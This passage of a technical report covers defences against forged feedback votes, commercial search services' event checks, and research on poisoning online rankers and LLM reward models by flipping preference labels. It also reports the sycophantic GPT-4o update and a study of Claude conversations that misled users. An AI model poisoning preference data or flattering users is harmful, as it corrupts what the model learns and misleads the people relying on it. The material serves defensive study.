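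A server that uses client-chosen keys should also keep different clients' keys apart. Jena and colleagues warn that if keys are easy to guess, an attacker could use another client's key to retrieve the reply stored for that client. They recommend looking up each reply by the key combined with information about the client that only the server has.

### How long to remember a used identifier

The server must remember a used identifier for as long as it would accept the token. *Implement infrastructure to verify jti*, a feature request for a software project, explains that the server can then forget the identifier because any earlier token with it would fail the expiry check.

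The retention period has to include any leeway the server allows for clocks that disagree. Suppose tokens last 30 minutes and the server allows another 3. If it deletes identifiers after exactly 30 minutes, each used token can be used for one more vote in the last 3 minutes. Attesto, the code library that AttestoPhoenix builds on, avoids this by keeping each identifier for the token's maximum age plus the leeway, plus one second for rounding.

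An operator that accepts late votes but marks them for later analysis must keep identifiers for as long as it accepts those votes. The simplest way to do this is to apply the uniqueness rule to the main table of votes, where rows usually stay for years. A separate, temporary list is mainly useful for services with heavy traffic. The search engine that serves 100,000 pages a second would collect about 59 million used identifiers in 33 minutes if 30% of its pages received one click each. Stored as 32-byte hashes, they would take up about 1.9 gigabytes, compared with 90 gigabytes for storing every displayed set for half an hour.

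A list of used tokens works only if each token has its own identifier. According to Connect2id, whose login server blocks replays by storing a hash of each identifier until the token expires, tokens without identifiers can be impossible to tell apart if they expire in the same second. On a feedback site, a user who opened the same page in two tabs might receive identical tokens, and the server would reject an honest second vote as a replay.

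### What to log about rejected votes

The checks and the uniqueness rule stop invalid votes from counting. Logging the rejected attempts helps operators detect attacks and bugs, though it does not prevent them. A script that casts valid but dishonest votes does not appear in this log, so a day with few rejections is not evidence that nobody is manipulating the results.

Each entry needs a reason code that identifies the check the vote failed. Most of the reasons have both innocent and hostile explanations:

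| Reason | Possible innocent cause | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bad signature | A new key has not reached every server | Someone is inventing or altering tokens |
| Expired token | The user left the page open | Someone is submitting a hoard of tokens |
| Wrong session | The user cleared their cookies before voting | Someone is moving tokens between accounts |
| Item not shown | The app sends the wrong item number | Someone is promoting an item directly |
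| Wrong position | The app counts positions from zero | Someone is exploiting a correction for position |
| Repeat, same choice | A network retry or double click | Replay |
| Repeat, different choice | The user had second thoughts | Someone is voting again after seeing the names |

It is easy to get positions wrong. In its list of common errors, Algolia reminds developers that the first result is in position 1, not 0, and that positions continue from page to page. With ten results per page, the third result on the second page is in position 13.

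Each entry should include the reason for the rejection, the server time, the session or account, the network address, the app version and the item the vote named. The item is especially useful because it may show who stood to gain. If the token failed its signature check, the sender could have written every field in it, so the log should mark those fields as unverified.

The log should not contain usable tokens. The IETF standard on login tokens warns that attackers can collect secret codes from logged web requests, and an employee who found unused feedback tokens in a log might vote with them. If the log stores a hash of each token instead, an analyst can still see that two attempts used the same token, but nobody can vote with the hash. *public.oauth dpop proofs*, the documentation for a database table that tracks used login proofs, similarly describes storing a hash of each identifier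 and the time the server first received it.

Rejected votes should go into a separate table that the training job has no permission to read. If all votes share one table and only a column marks the valid ones, a single query that omits the filter would feed every forged vote into the model.

The operator should not count rejected votes against the item they were cast for. If invalid votes for model A automatically lowered its score, a competitor could damage A's ranking by sending thousands of forged votes for it.

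### Choosing an alert threshold

Operators need to know how many rejections are normal before they can recognise an unusual day. Suppose a site expects 100 invalid attempts a day. If the attempts are independent of each other and occur at a steady average rate λ, the number per day follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k attempts is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around the average, is the square root of λ. For an average of 100 it is 10, so a day with 150 attempts is five standard deviations above the average. Chance alone would produce 150 or more attempts in a day about once in 1,450 years, so 150 looks like a very safe threshold.

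In practice such days will be more common, because rejections are not independent. One phone that loses its connection may send five retries, and one faulty update may affect thousands of users. If the standard deviation in the site's own records is 30, then 150 is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and the site can expect a day like that about every three weeks. An operator should therefore measure the spread over several weeks of its own logs and, if traffic varies through the week, compare each day with the same weekday in other weeks.

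A threshold on the total can miss a small, concentrated attack. Suppose the 100 daily rejections are spread evenly over 100 items, and one day a single item receives 15 while the others receive their usual 99. The total is 114, well within the normal range. But under the Poisson model, an item that averages one rejection a day has about a 3 in 10 trillion chance of receiving 15 or more. Separate thresholds for each item and reason would catch this, but they create more opportunities for false alarms. If there are 1,000 daily counts and each exceeds its threshold by chance one day in 1,000, there will be about one false alarm a day.

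Broken clients will probably cause many of the large alarms. If a new version of an app starts counting positions from zero, the server will reject every vote from it. Rejections would rise suddenly on the day of the update, nearly all from one version but spread over thousands of accounts and many items. An attack is more likely to favour a few items. These patterns are only clues, since a script can send any version number. A broken client also needs fixing quickly to protect the data, because the site loses the votes of everyone who installed the update, and those people may differ from other users.

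### Floods

An attacker can send huge numbers of obviously invalid votes to hide a smaller attack. A million requests with bad signatures might fill the log's storage, or occupy the staff while the attacker uses 40 better-made requests to test another check. The operator might even switch off the alerts in response to the flood.

The server can limit this by counting every rejection but keeping full details of only a sample from the largest groups. If it keeps one in 1,000 of the requests with bad signatures and all 40 of the unusual requests, the flood leaves 1,000 entries and the 40 remain easy to find. The server has to sample each rejection reason separately, because a one-in-1,000 sample of the entire log would probably contain none of the 40.

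A flood can also raise the level the site treats as normal. If 29 days have 100 rejections each and one day has 3,100, the average for the month is 200, and an alert based on it would be much less sensitive. The median, the middle value when the days are sorted by number of rejections, stays at 100. An attacker could still increase the numbers a little every week until the median rose too, so someone should occasionally compare the current level with the level several months earlier.

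### Personal data

Network addresses and account names can identify people, and most people in a log of rejected votes may have done no more than leave a page open. Logging rejected votes does not require storing these people's conversations, which are far more sensitive than the votes.

Replacing each network address with an ordinary hash provides little privacy. IPv4 addresses, which are still common, have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so anyone with the log could hash them all and find the match. A hash that uses a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret. If the operator changes the key each month and destroys the old one, analysts can link attempts within a month, but nobody can later recover the addresses.

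The operator must also decide how long to keep individual entries. It might delete them after 60 or 90 days and keep only the daily counts for each reason and item, which are enough to set thresholds. Deleting entries sooner protects users better but makes slow attacks harder to investigate, which matters particularly for a leaderboard that calculates scores from its full history of votes. If an operator discovers after a year that a group of accounts was sending forged votes, it may want to re-examine the valid votes from those accounts, but it can't identify the accounts if it has deleted every record that linked them.

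### Explicit errors or silent rejection

A server can tell the sender why it rejected a vote. Jena and colleagues recommend errors that link to the documentation, and Algolia offers developers a debugging tool that lists failed events with the reason for each. A developer whose app counts from zero can then find the mistake in minutes. But according to Algolia's documentation, events without a query identifier produce no error message, so a developer who relies on errors would not discover the problem. The service needs the identifier to connect a click to the search that led to it, and features such as re-ranking depend on that connection.

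Attackers can use rejection messages to find out which check stopped them and to confirm when they have got past it. A site can instead report that the vote succeeded but leave it out of the count. An attacker might then waste days on votes that have no effect. They could still discover this by watching the public results, especially for a new item, where a few hundred missing votes would be obvious. It would take longer on a busy leaderboard, because other people's votes also move the scores.

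Silent rejection is harder on honest users. If the server wrongly rejects someone's vote, they still see a confirmation, so they have no reason to complain and may go on voting for months without effect. The operator also misses the complaints that would have revealed the fault. There is also an ethical objection, because the operator tells users it has counted votes that it has discarded.

Explicit errors seem better for protocol checks in most cases. Hiding them protects little, because an attacker who learns that a signature is wrong is no closer to knowing the key, and a message that a token has expired reveals only what the attacker could learn by waiting. Sites that number their impressions in sequence are an exception, since different errors for "no such impression" and "not your impression" would help someone find out which impressions exist. Those sites can return the same error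 for both, or switch to random identifiers.

Secrecy matters more when a site excludes valid votes because their pattern looks suspicious. If the site told the sender which pattern it had detected, the sender could change it and try again. The site could delay its decision so that the sender can't connect the decision to a particular vote. It could also say in its published rules that it removes votes it believes to be dishonest, and confirm only that it has received a vote, which is true whether or not the vote eventually counts.

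## What live systems check, and what abuse has been seen

Companies that sell search and recommendation software publish the format of the feedback they accept, because their customers' developers have to write the code that sends it. This documentation gives outsiders some idea of which checks commercial systems run. But companies write it to help honest developers, so a service may have undocumented defences against forgery.

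### Algolia

When a shopper searches a site that uses Algolia with click analytics switched on, the search engine returns the results with a queryID, a string of 32 hexadecimal digits that identifies the search. If the shopper clicks a product, the web page sends Algolia an event. Algolia's *Clicked object IDs after search* requires this event to include the queryID, the product's identifier and position, the name of the index (the searchable catalogue) and a user token, a pseudonym for the shopper. The queryID resembles the impression identifier in the stored design because it points to a search that Algolia ran.

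When an event arrives, Algolia checks that its fields have the right format. It does not check at this stage whether the index, product or user exists. Algolia's *Send events* warns developers that a success response does not mean any of the company's features can use the event.

Algolia runs further checks when its features use stored events. Dynamic Re-Ranking, which reorders results using past behaviour, ignores an event if its queryID does not match a real search or if the product is not in the shop's index. Checking the index is much weaker than checking that the product was among the results shown, since a shop with 50,000 products might display only 20 for a given search. Algolia does not document whether it compares the clicked product with those 20, or the reported position with the true one.

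Algolia's time limit depends partly on the sender's honesty, because the sender supplies the event's timestamp. Algolia uses the arrival time only if the sender leaves the timestamp out. The timestamp must fall within an hour of the search, and the search can be at most four days old. The one-hour rule will catch a badly set clock or a batch with the wrong dates, but it can't establish when the click happened. Algolia's reference page gives a general limit of 30 days for timestamps, without explaining how this fits with the four days in its guide.

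Every request needs an API key, which identifies the sender's account. For events, Algolia asks for a key with the "search" permission. It also recommends sending events straight from users' devices, so the key has to be in code that every visitor's browser downloads. The key identifies the shop but is no evidence that a particular shopper clicked. The user token isn't evidence of that either, because the client supplies it and the interface checks only its format.

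Algolia also lets a shop collect events on its own server and forward them. Algolia suggests this for shops that lose data to ad blockers, but a shop could also use the server to run the checks that Algolia doesn't document. The server could compare each click with the shopper's session and a log of displayed products, then forward only the events that pass.

### Four other services

Google's AI Commerce Search runs search and recommendations for online shops. According to Google Cloud's *Attribution tokens*, it returns a token with each search that is unique to that search and associated with one visitor. The token encodes the full request and response, including the identifiers of the returned products, so it carries the displayed set as a token in the signed design does. Google Cloud doesn't state whether the token is signed. The shop sends the token back in a "search event", along with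 its own list of the products. Google Cloud doesn't explain what happens if the two lists differ.

If a search event arrives without a token, Google treats it as coming from another company's search engine. This can be legitimate, since shops sometimes compare two engines side by side. Google warns that missing tokens can make training inaccurate, and its dashboard reports an error if fewer than 95% of events have them. Google contradicts itself about later actions. In one passage it asks for the token when a shopper adds a product to the cart, but in another it tells developers to put the token only in the search event.

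According to Google Cloud's *Record real-time user events*, Google cannot train on an event for a product missing from the shop's current catalogue, and customers should investigate if such events reach 5% of the total. As with Algolia, the sender can supply the time of the event. For websites, Google offers a script that includes an API key. For mobile apps, it recommends sending events through the shop's own server, which keeps the key off the phone.

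Coveo, another search software company, requires each click to include the identifier from the search response. Its ranking models use this identifier to connect clicks to searches, according to Coveo's *Log click events*. The sender also needs an access token. If that is a search token, Coveo can take the username from it rather than from the request, which makes it harder to submit clicks under someone else's name.

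Coveo tells developers to send 1 when they don't know an item's position, which makes an unknown position look the same as a click on the top result. Coveo uses positions to judge its query suggestions, so a site that always sent 1 would make poor suggestions look good even without an attack. Coveo also tells developers that the item's title and address must match those in the search response, but it does not state that its servers check this.

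Customers can inspect their data in Coveo's monitoring tools, but Coveo's *Event browser* notes that the browser cannot reveal clicks that refer to a nonexistent search. Coveo's models may still discard such clicks. *Event errors*, also from Coveo, describes a separate view that counts events with format errors and lets an analyst open samples. This view is a limited version of the log of rejected votes described earlier, since it would not show a forged event with correctly formatted fields.

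If several events have the same event ID, the recommendation service Amazon Personalize trains only on the first, according to AWS's *Event*. The sender chooses the ID, so this rule handles accidental retries but has the same weakness as other client-chosen keys. If the sender leaves the ID out, the service generates a new one for each event, so two copies of a click get different IDs.

Senders can also attach a list of the items they have shown the user. *package types*, a reference for developers using the Go programming language, describes this as a way to record impressions manually. The sender then reports both what was shown and what the user chose. That is reasonable if the sender is the shop's own server, but a list from a customer's browser would not help check a click from the same browser.

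Microsoft's Azure Personalizer ranked a list of possible actions sent by an app, such as articles to recommend. The app then reported a reward between 0 and 1 for that event. Microsoft's *Personalizer API* assigns the reward to the event's top-ranked action. The service needs no membership check because the reward request has no field in which to name an item the user never saw.

The service kept the details of each event for up to 48 hours to match rewards to rankings, according to Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Personalizer*. The operator chose how long to wait for a reward. The service logged rewards that arrived later but did not learn from them, according to Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop*. If several rewards arrived for one event, the operator could keep the earliest or add them up. Adding suits an app that reports 0.2 when someone opens an article and another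 0.5 when they finish it, but it also lets repeated requests increase the total.

Of the five services, Azure Personalizer has the most complete documented checks. Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources in September 2023 and set October 1, 2026 as the service's retirement date.

In this comparison, "unknown" means that the cited documentation leaves the point open.

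| Service | Identifier | Time limit | Membership check | Duplicates | Problem events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algolia | queryID, returned with the search | Timestamp within an hour of the search; search at most four days old | Unknown; product must exist in the index | Unknown | Error for bad format; re-ranking ignores unmatched queryIDs |
| Coveo | Search identifier, returned with the search | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Counts format errors and shows samples |
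| Google Cloud (AI Commerce Search) | Attribution token, returned with the search | Unknown | Unknown; product must exist in the catalogue | Unknown | Does not train on missing products; attributes events without tokens to another search engine |
| AWS (Amazon Personalize) | Event ID, chosen by the sender or generated by the service | Unknown | Unknown; sender can list the items shown | Trains only on the first event with a given ID | Unknown |
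| Microsoft (Azure Personalizer) | Event ID, linked to the ranking | Set by the operator | Unnecessary; reward goes to the top-ranked action | Operator chooses "earliest" or "sum" | Logs late rewards but does not learn from them |

### Attribution or protection against forgery

The search companies seem to have built these identifiers mainly to work out which search led to which click or purchase. Google describes its token this way and treats a missing one as a data-quality problem. In an archived guide, *Keep track of query IDs*, Algolia tells developers to pass the queryID from page to page in the web address, where anyone who receives a copied link can read it. This is sensible if the queryID is only a reference number, but would be careless if it were a secret. Algolia's *Changelog* also describes an update that lets its browser software determine the queryID from the shopper's most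 recent relevant search, so developers no longer have to track it.

Attribution and protection require much of the same data. Google's token already contains the list of returned products, and Algolia and Coveo issue an identifier for each search, so all three have at least part of what a membership check needs. They may already run this check without documenting it. A customer that needs to know would have to ask the company or test the service using its own account.

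How much a missing check matters depends on who would gain from a forged click. A shop that sells only its own goods has few obvious attackers, apart from a competitor trying to worsen its search results. On a marketplace, thousands of sellers may compete in the same search, and each would benefit from ranking higher. Both businesses can buy the same search software, but the marketplace has a much stronger reason to check events on its own server first.

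Google notes that customers who stream events directly have little opportunity to investigate them afterwards, and it recommends storing events in a staging area before importing them. Customers who have imported incorrect events have to ask Google how to correct them. A marketplace that discovered a month of forged clicks would need its own copy of the events to identify the false ones and retrain on the rest.

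### Known manipulation and what it leaves out

Coveo's documentation provides some evidence that automated clicks reach commercial ranking systems. Coveo labels events from bots but does not block them automatically, and customers can filter them out of their reports. Many bots serve harmless purposes, such as site testing, so the label does not show that anyone was trying to change a ranking. But these bots can still distort a learned ranker if the training job treats their clicks as human preferences.

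In a January 2025 note included in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Arena wrote that it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its AI leaderboard rankings. The researchers had reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024 and ran all their experiments in simulation, so their work did not affect the live site.

The statement carries some weight because Arena already had defences, including a system for detecting malicious users. But Arena could report only the attempts it had noticed, and valid but dishonest votes are hard to detect. The statement is also 21 months old, so it doesn't cover anything since.

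A simple calculation shows how little can follow from having noticed no attacks. Suppose an operator detects each attack with probability d, independently of the others. After n attacks, the chance that it has detected none is

P(none detected) = (1 − d)^n

If d is 5%, there is a 36% chance that the operator has noticed none of 20 attacks. For 58 attacks, the chance is still slightly above 5%, so a clean record would not rule out 58 attacks at the usual 5% significance level. If d is 50%, a clean record would rule out more than four attacks at that level. A clean record is therefore much stronger evidence when the operator has good detection, but outsiders usually don't know how good it is.

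Operators can estimate what share of attacks they detect by having a team carry out test attacks. The team records each false vote in a separate file so that staff can remove it afterwards. Past incidents can't be used to calculate this share, because operators don't know how many attacks they missed. If the detectors catch 15 of 20 test attacks, the estimated detection rate for that kind of attack is 75%. The rate may be much lower for methods the team did not think of.

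Operators may also disclose only some of the attacks they detect. They can delete false votes and correct the ranking without announcing it, and a company that sells evaluations has a commercial reason to avoid publicity about manipulated results. Operators have good security reasons for silence too, since a detailed account of how they caught one attacker would help the next one avoid detection.

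A shop that relies on an outside search company may lack the tools to notice an attack. Algolia's debugger can match events only to the last 1,000 searches, so on a site with ten searches a second, it covers less than the last two minutes. Coveo's event browser can't show that a click refers to a search that never happened. Someone investigating a suspicious rise in a product's ranking would probably need the shop's own logs.

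Any count of attacks also depends on how the operator classifies surges of votes, which could come from a script or from people who sincerely like a new model. The operator will undercount attacks if it labels only the clearest cases as manipulation, and will accuse honest voters if it labels every surge that way.

None of this shows that attacks are common. A clean record from a competent operator is reasonable evidence against large, crude attacks, which are the easiest to notice, but much weaker evidence against a few hundred carefully spread votes.

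### Honest ratings that changed a model

Feedback can cause trouble even when nobody manipulates it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had trained the update partly on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not describe an attack, and there is no reason to think the ratings were dishonest.

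This case shows that thumbs data can reach a model used by the public and help change its behaviour. It doesn't show how many false ratings an attacker would need, because the honest ratings came from very many people who tended to reward the same thing, while an attacker would control only a small share of the total.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that could lead users to believe false things, adopt judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received thumbs up more often than the average conversation. In one recurring pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged. The severe forms were rare, and the most common one appeared in fewer than one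 in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations analysed.

The researchers also tested a preference model, which plays the same role as a reward model, on invented prompts. It sometimes scored the riskier answers higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Developers therefore can't assume that a reward model will correct for this tendency in users' ratings.

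In Sharma and colleagues' historical data, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause, but suggest that different people may have been leaving ratings or that users may have come to trust AI more. The mix of honest feedback can change substantially within a year, so a detector that compares today's ratings with last year's could mistake such a change for an attack.

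### AutoEval, a reward model that votes

According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEval on July 30, 2026, to rank new models before enough people have voted on them. AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of past user votes comparing models on Arena's live site. Arena reports that this reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading language models asked to act as judges.

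To rank a new model, AutoEval follows four steps:

1. It samples real prompts and answers from the live site.
2. It has the new model answer the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and AutoEval converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the new model's answer wins.
4. It combines these predicted votes with human votes on other models to calculate the new model's place on the leaderboard.

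The third step uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so an answer that leads by 0.2 earns the new model about 55% of a vote. The process takes less than an hour, and Arena labels the result as an AutoEval score until enough human votes arrive to validate it.

Arena tested the method with a reward model trained on votes through April 2026. For models released after that date, the AutoEval and live rankings had a correlation above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell well within the margin of error of the live scores. In head-to-head comparisons across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when the gap was more than 15.

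AutoEval makes a new model's score harder to manipulate in the model's first hours, when it has few votes. This is because the AutoEval score does not depend on votes for that model, and Arena chooses the prompts. Later, if the model's live score rose far above its AutoEval score, Arena would have a reason to check the votes for manipulation, although the reward model might have underestimated a new style of answer.

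But false votes can now affect models released after the votes were cast. Suppose someone had spent a year voting for one company's models, whose answers share a recognisable style. A reward model trained on those votes might score that style higher, which would favour the company's next release. If the new model would otherwise have tied with its opponents, a 0.1 increase in its answers' scores on every prompt would raise its rating by about 17 Elo points. That is more than the 15-point gap above which AutoEval made no mistakes in Arena's test.

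The 0.1 is an assumption, and such an attack might have no measurable effect. A thousand false votes would be 0.03% of 3 million, but they could matter more if they all favoured the same unusual feature. The reward model might still learn nothing from them if honest voters disliked that feature.

Arena also uses votes to train the kind of models it ranks. In October 2026 it described a method for improving image generators with 5 million of its votes, and reported that the method had raised one of them, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on its live text-to-image leaderboard. A false vote in that dataset could affect both the ranking and the training of a model that later enters it.

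Arena's test of AutoEval does not show whether false votes have affected the reward model, because it measures agreement with live votes. If the same people kept voting dishonestly after April 2026, their preferences would affect both the training data and the live scores. The reward model would then predict the manipulated ranking accurately, so the correlation would remain high.

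## Mathematical results on how far false judgments can move a learned system

Suppose model A wins 700 of 1,000 comparisons with model B, and a fault then reverses 10% of the stored results at random. On average, A loses 70 of its 700 wins and gains 30 of B's 300, so it still leads by 660 to 340. If the fault reverses a share e of the results, A's expected share of the wins is 0.7 − 0.4e, which falls to one half only when e reaches 50%. Random errors below that rate shrink A's measured lead but do not, on average, put B ahead.

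An attacker who can choose which results to reverse, or flip, needs to flip only 201 comparisons that A won, while one who can only add votes needs 401. Each flip takes a win from A and gives it to B, so it changes the lead by two, whereas an added vote changes it by one.

| Change | Number of votes | Result (A to B) | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips of 10% | About 100 | 660 to 340 | Nobody; this is honest error |
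| Targeted flips | 201 | 499 to 501 | An insider or a paid annotator |
| Added votes | 401 | 700 to 701 | Any user |

Adding votes becomes less efficient relative to flipping them when the attacker wants a bigger change. To reduce A's share from p to q in n comparisons, an attacker must flip n(p − q) votes or add n(p − q)/q. With 1,000 comparisons, taking A from 70% to 10% requires 600 flips or 6,000 added votes.

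Users of a public feedback channel can normally add feedback but not change what others have submitted. A user who prefers A but votes for B shifts the lead by two compared with an honest vote, but can do this only with their own votes. Much of the theory of poisoned preferences instead assumes an attacker who can flip labels throughout a dataset, as an insider or a dishonest annotator could.

### Rankers that learn from each click

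An online ranker changes its ordering as clicks arrive. In each round it displays an ordered list of K items chosen from L, records the clicks and updates its estimates. Zuo and colleagues studied how many clicks an attacker must change to promote a chosen item, as did Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023).

Their attacker sees every list and the user's clicks on it, and can add or erase clicks before the ranker records them. Over T rounds, the attack succeeds if the ranker promotes the target in all but o(T) rounds and the attacker changes only o(T) clicks in total. Here o(T) means a quantity that grows more slowly than T, so its ratio to T shrinks towards zero. Zuo and colleagues count a round as a success if the target is anywhere in the list, while Wang and colleagues require it to be at the top.

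Many online rankers use an "upper confidence bound". They score each item by its recorded click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the ranker displays the item more often. Zuo and colleagues' attacker erases clicks on rival items until their recorded rates are at least a margin Δ below the target's. The ranker then displays a rival only when the rival's bonus is large enough to make up the difference. If the bonus is √(c ln t / n), where t is the round, n is the number of times the ranker has displayed the rival and c is a constant, this can happen only while

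n < c ln t / Δ^2

The attacker needs to change clicks only in those rounds, so the number of changed clicks grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. If a ranker displays one of L items per round and the margin is Δ, then by the theorem it will, with high probability, choose the target in at least T − (L − 1)(1 + 3 ln T / Δ^2) rounds. With ten items, a margin of 0.1 and a million rounds, the ranker chooses the target at least 96% of the time, even though users prefer other items.

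Longer lists can increase the amount of false feedback the attack needs. In the position-based model, where users are less likely to look further down the page, the bound on that amount is proportional to 1/κ^2, where κ is the chance that a user examines the last position. If κ is 0.1, the bound is 100 times as large as it would be if users always looked at the whole list. Zuo and colleagues obtain a similar logarithmic bound for the cascade model, in which a user reads from the top and stops at the first appealing item. They also describe an attack that doesn't require the attacker to know the ranking algorithm, as long as it normally displays inferior items in only about log T of the T rounds.

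The attacker has to leave clicks on some other items alone, because the ranker must fill the K − 1 places not taken by the target. In Zuo and colleagues' simulations of 100,000 rounds, an attack that erased clicks on everything except the target failed, even though it changed a very large number of clicks. Their own method spared a chosen set of K − 1 other items. On film-rating data, it changed 40% fewer clicks than a cruder attack that erased every click outside such a set.

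Wang and colleagues exploit rankers that make permanent decisions. One of these, BatchRank, divides items into groups once it has enough clicks, and from then on always places the stronger group above the weaker one. In their "attack-then-quit" strategy, the attacker registers a click on the target every time it appears and erases all other clicks. After 16L ln T rounds the attacker stops, and BatchRank keeps the target in first place for the remaining rounds. The cost is at most K clicks per round of the attack. With 50 items and five places, the sizes Wang and colleagues used in their simulations, the formula gives these results:

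| Total rounds | Rounds under attack | Share of rounds | Most clicks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9,200 | 9.2% | 46,000 |
| 10 million | 12,900 | 0.13% | 64,000 |
| 1 billion | 16,600 | 0.0017% | 83,000 |

The service's traffic grows ten-thousandfold in this table, but the maximum amount of tampering less than doubles. If an attacker had to change clicks in a fixed 5% of rounds, the number of attacked rounds would rise from 5,000 to 50 million. Tampering that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is worrying because an operator can't rely on years of honest clicks to make an early attack impractical or to undo it. The same strategy works with high probability against TopRank, which records lasting judgments between pairs of items, and the tampering required is again proportional to log T.

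These results show that this much manipulation is enough for an attack to succeed, but less may also work. Zuo and colleagues note that nobody had proved a minimum, even for rankers that display one item at a time.

### What an ordinary user can do to an online ranker

Both papers' click attacks depend on erasing other people's clicks. Wang and colleagues suggest that click farms, which pay people or run devices to produce fake clicks, could carry out such attacks in practice. But a click farm controls only its own sessions, so it can withhold its own clicks on a rival but can't remove those of honest users.

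This changes the cost completely. Suppose honest users click the target 10% of the time and a rival 30% of the time when they see them. An attacker controls a share s of all sessions, always clicks the target and never clicks the rival. If the ranker displays both items equally often, their recorded rates are

Target: 0.1(1 − s) + s

Rival: 0.3(1 − s)

These are equal when s is one sixth. Over a million rounds, the attacker would need about 167,000 sessions, and over a billion rounds about 167 million. If the attacker stopped, honest clicks would gradually push the target back down. The number of sessions the attacker needs is therefore proportional to the traffic, unless the ranker makes permanent decisions. With a ranker like BatchRank, an attacker who supplied enough of the early clicks might be able to stop once the ranker had made the wrong decision. Operators can reduce that risk by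 having the ranker keep testing items it has already demoted.

Wang and colleagues also describe an attack in which malicious software in the browser changes the list on the user's screen. The ranker credits the user's clicks on the altered list to the same positions in the list it sent. The attacker replaces strong rivals with unappealing items, so the rivals seem to attract few clicks. This works against any ranker that would otherwise learn to show the best list in nearly every round. It also defeats the membership check, because the server's record of what it sent is genuine but does not match what the user saw. However, the attacker must control users' browsers and have already placed the unappealing items in the catalogue.

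Wang and colleagues left designing rankers that resist these attacks to future work, but they cite earlier research by Golrezaei and colleagues on product rankings that are robust to fake users. Fake users are much closer to the kind of threat that a public feedback channel allows.

### Finding the cheapest labels to flip

Developers usually train reward models and preference-tuned chatbots on a stored dataset of comparisons, so an attacker's options depend on the whole dataset. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculated the fewest labels a dishonest annotator must flip to produce a chosen reward model. They assumed the annotator can see the labelled dataset and change any label, but cannot edit the prompts or answers.

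They assume that the reward model turns each answer into a fixed list of n numbers, called features, and scores it with a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the weights until, for every feature, the total over all comparisons of

(label − predicted probability) × (difference in the feature between the two answers)

is zero. The labels affect the result only through these totals. Two sets of flips that change every total by the same amount therefore produce exactly the same reward model, even if one contains many more flips.

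For example, suppose a reward model's only feature is length, and an attacker who wants it to favour long answers flips ten comparisons in which annotators preferred an answer that was 20 words shorter. These flips change the total by 200 words. The attacker could get the same reward model by flipping two comparisons in which the preferred answer was 100 words shorter.

With thousands of features, the attacker must match thousands of totals at once. Kusaka and colleagues express this as an optimisation problem that standard software can solve:

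minimise the size of z, subject to Φz = Φd, with every label staying between 0 and 1

Here d is the list of label changes in the original attack, z is the smaller list, and Φ is a table of the feature differences in every comparison. If the dataset has far more comparisons than the model has features, many lists satisfy the conditions, so the attacker has a good chance of finding a small one. If there are at least as many features as comparisons, there may be only one list, and the attack can't be made smaller. Attacking a reward model with richer fixed features therefore takes at least as much label changing.

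They also derive a lower bound on the total label change an attacker must make. Let Pd be the part of the label changes that affects the reward model, excluding changes that cancel out. The bound is the sum of the squared entries of Pd, divided by its largest absolute entry. In simulations, the total change required lay between this bound and three to four times that amount.

To test the method on language models, Kusaka and colleagues started with an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer answers. They then searched for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. They needed 8–13% fewer flips on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, depending on the model, and 20–30% fewer on one of about 161,000.

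The larger reductions in the number of flipped labels also weakened the attack. For Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest of the three models, the number of flips on the larger dataset fell from about 8,000 to 5,600, but the increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%. This may be partly because the theory does not fully describe real training. It treats labels as probabilities that the attacker can adjust by any amount, whereas an actual label is one answer or the other. It also assumes fixed features, but these models' features changed during training. Kusaka and colleagues show that, in the worst case, changing features could let an attack succeed with much less change to the labels, though they consider that case too pessimistic for practical use.

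### When a small number of flips cannot work

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study the same kind of attacker against DPO, a tuning method that needs no separate reward model. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and "offline" means that the developer collects the feedback before training. They use a simplified "log-linear" model, in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features.

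Training follows the gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and strength of the push on each weight, and settles where the gradient is zero. Yang and colleagues prove that flipping one label changes the gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the current weights. The setting β controls how far the tuned model may move from its starting point.

The attacker can use this to plan the flips before training begins. They compute the gradient that honest data would produce at the weights they want, then look for flips whose combined effect cancels it. If each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, the difference between two answers' vectors has length at most 2, so one flip can change the gradient by at most 2β. Cancelling a gradient of length G therefore takes at least G/(2β) flips.

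The true number can be much higher, because flips that push in different directions do not reinforce each other. Let B be the largest effect of a single flip, and let μ measure how closely any two flips' directions can line up, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. No attack with K flips can exactly cancel the gradient if

G^2 > B^2 × (K + μK(K − 1))

Suppose B is 1 and G is 10. The inequality then rules out any attack with fewer than 10 flips if the flips can be parallel, fewer than 28 if μ is 0.1, and fewer than 100 if all the flips are perpendicular. A developer could use it to show that a given number of false labels cannot reach a particular target. If the inequality fails, the attack may still be impossible, because the available flips may not add up to the right direction.

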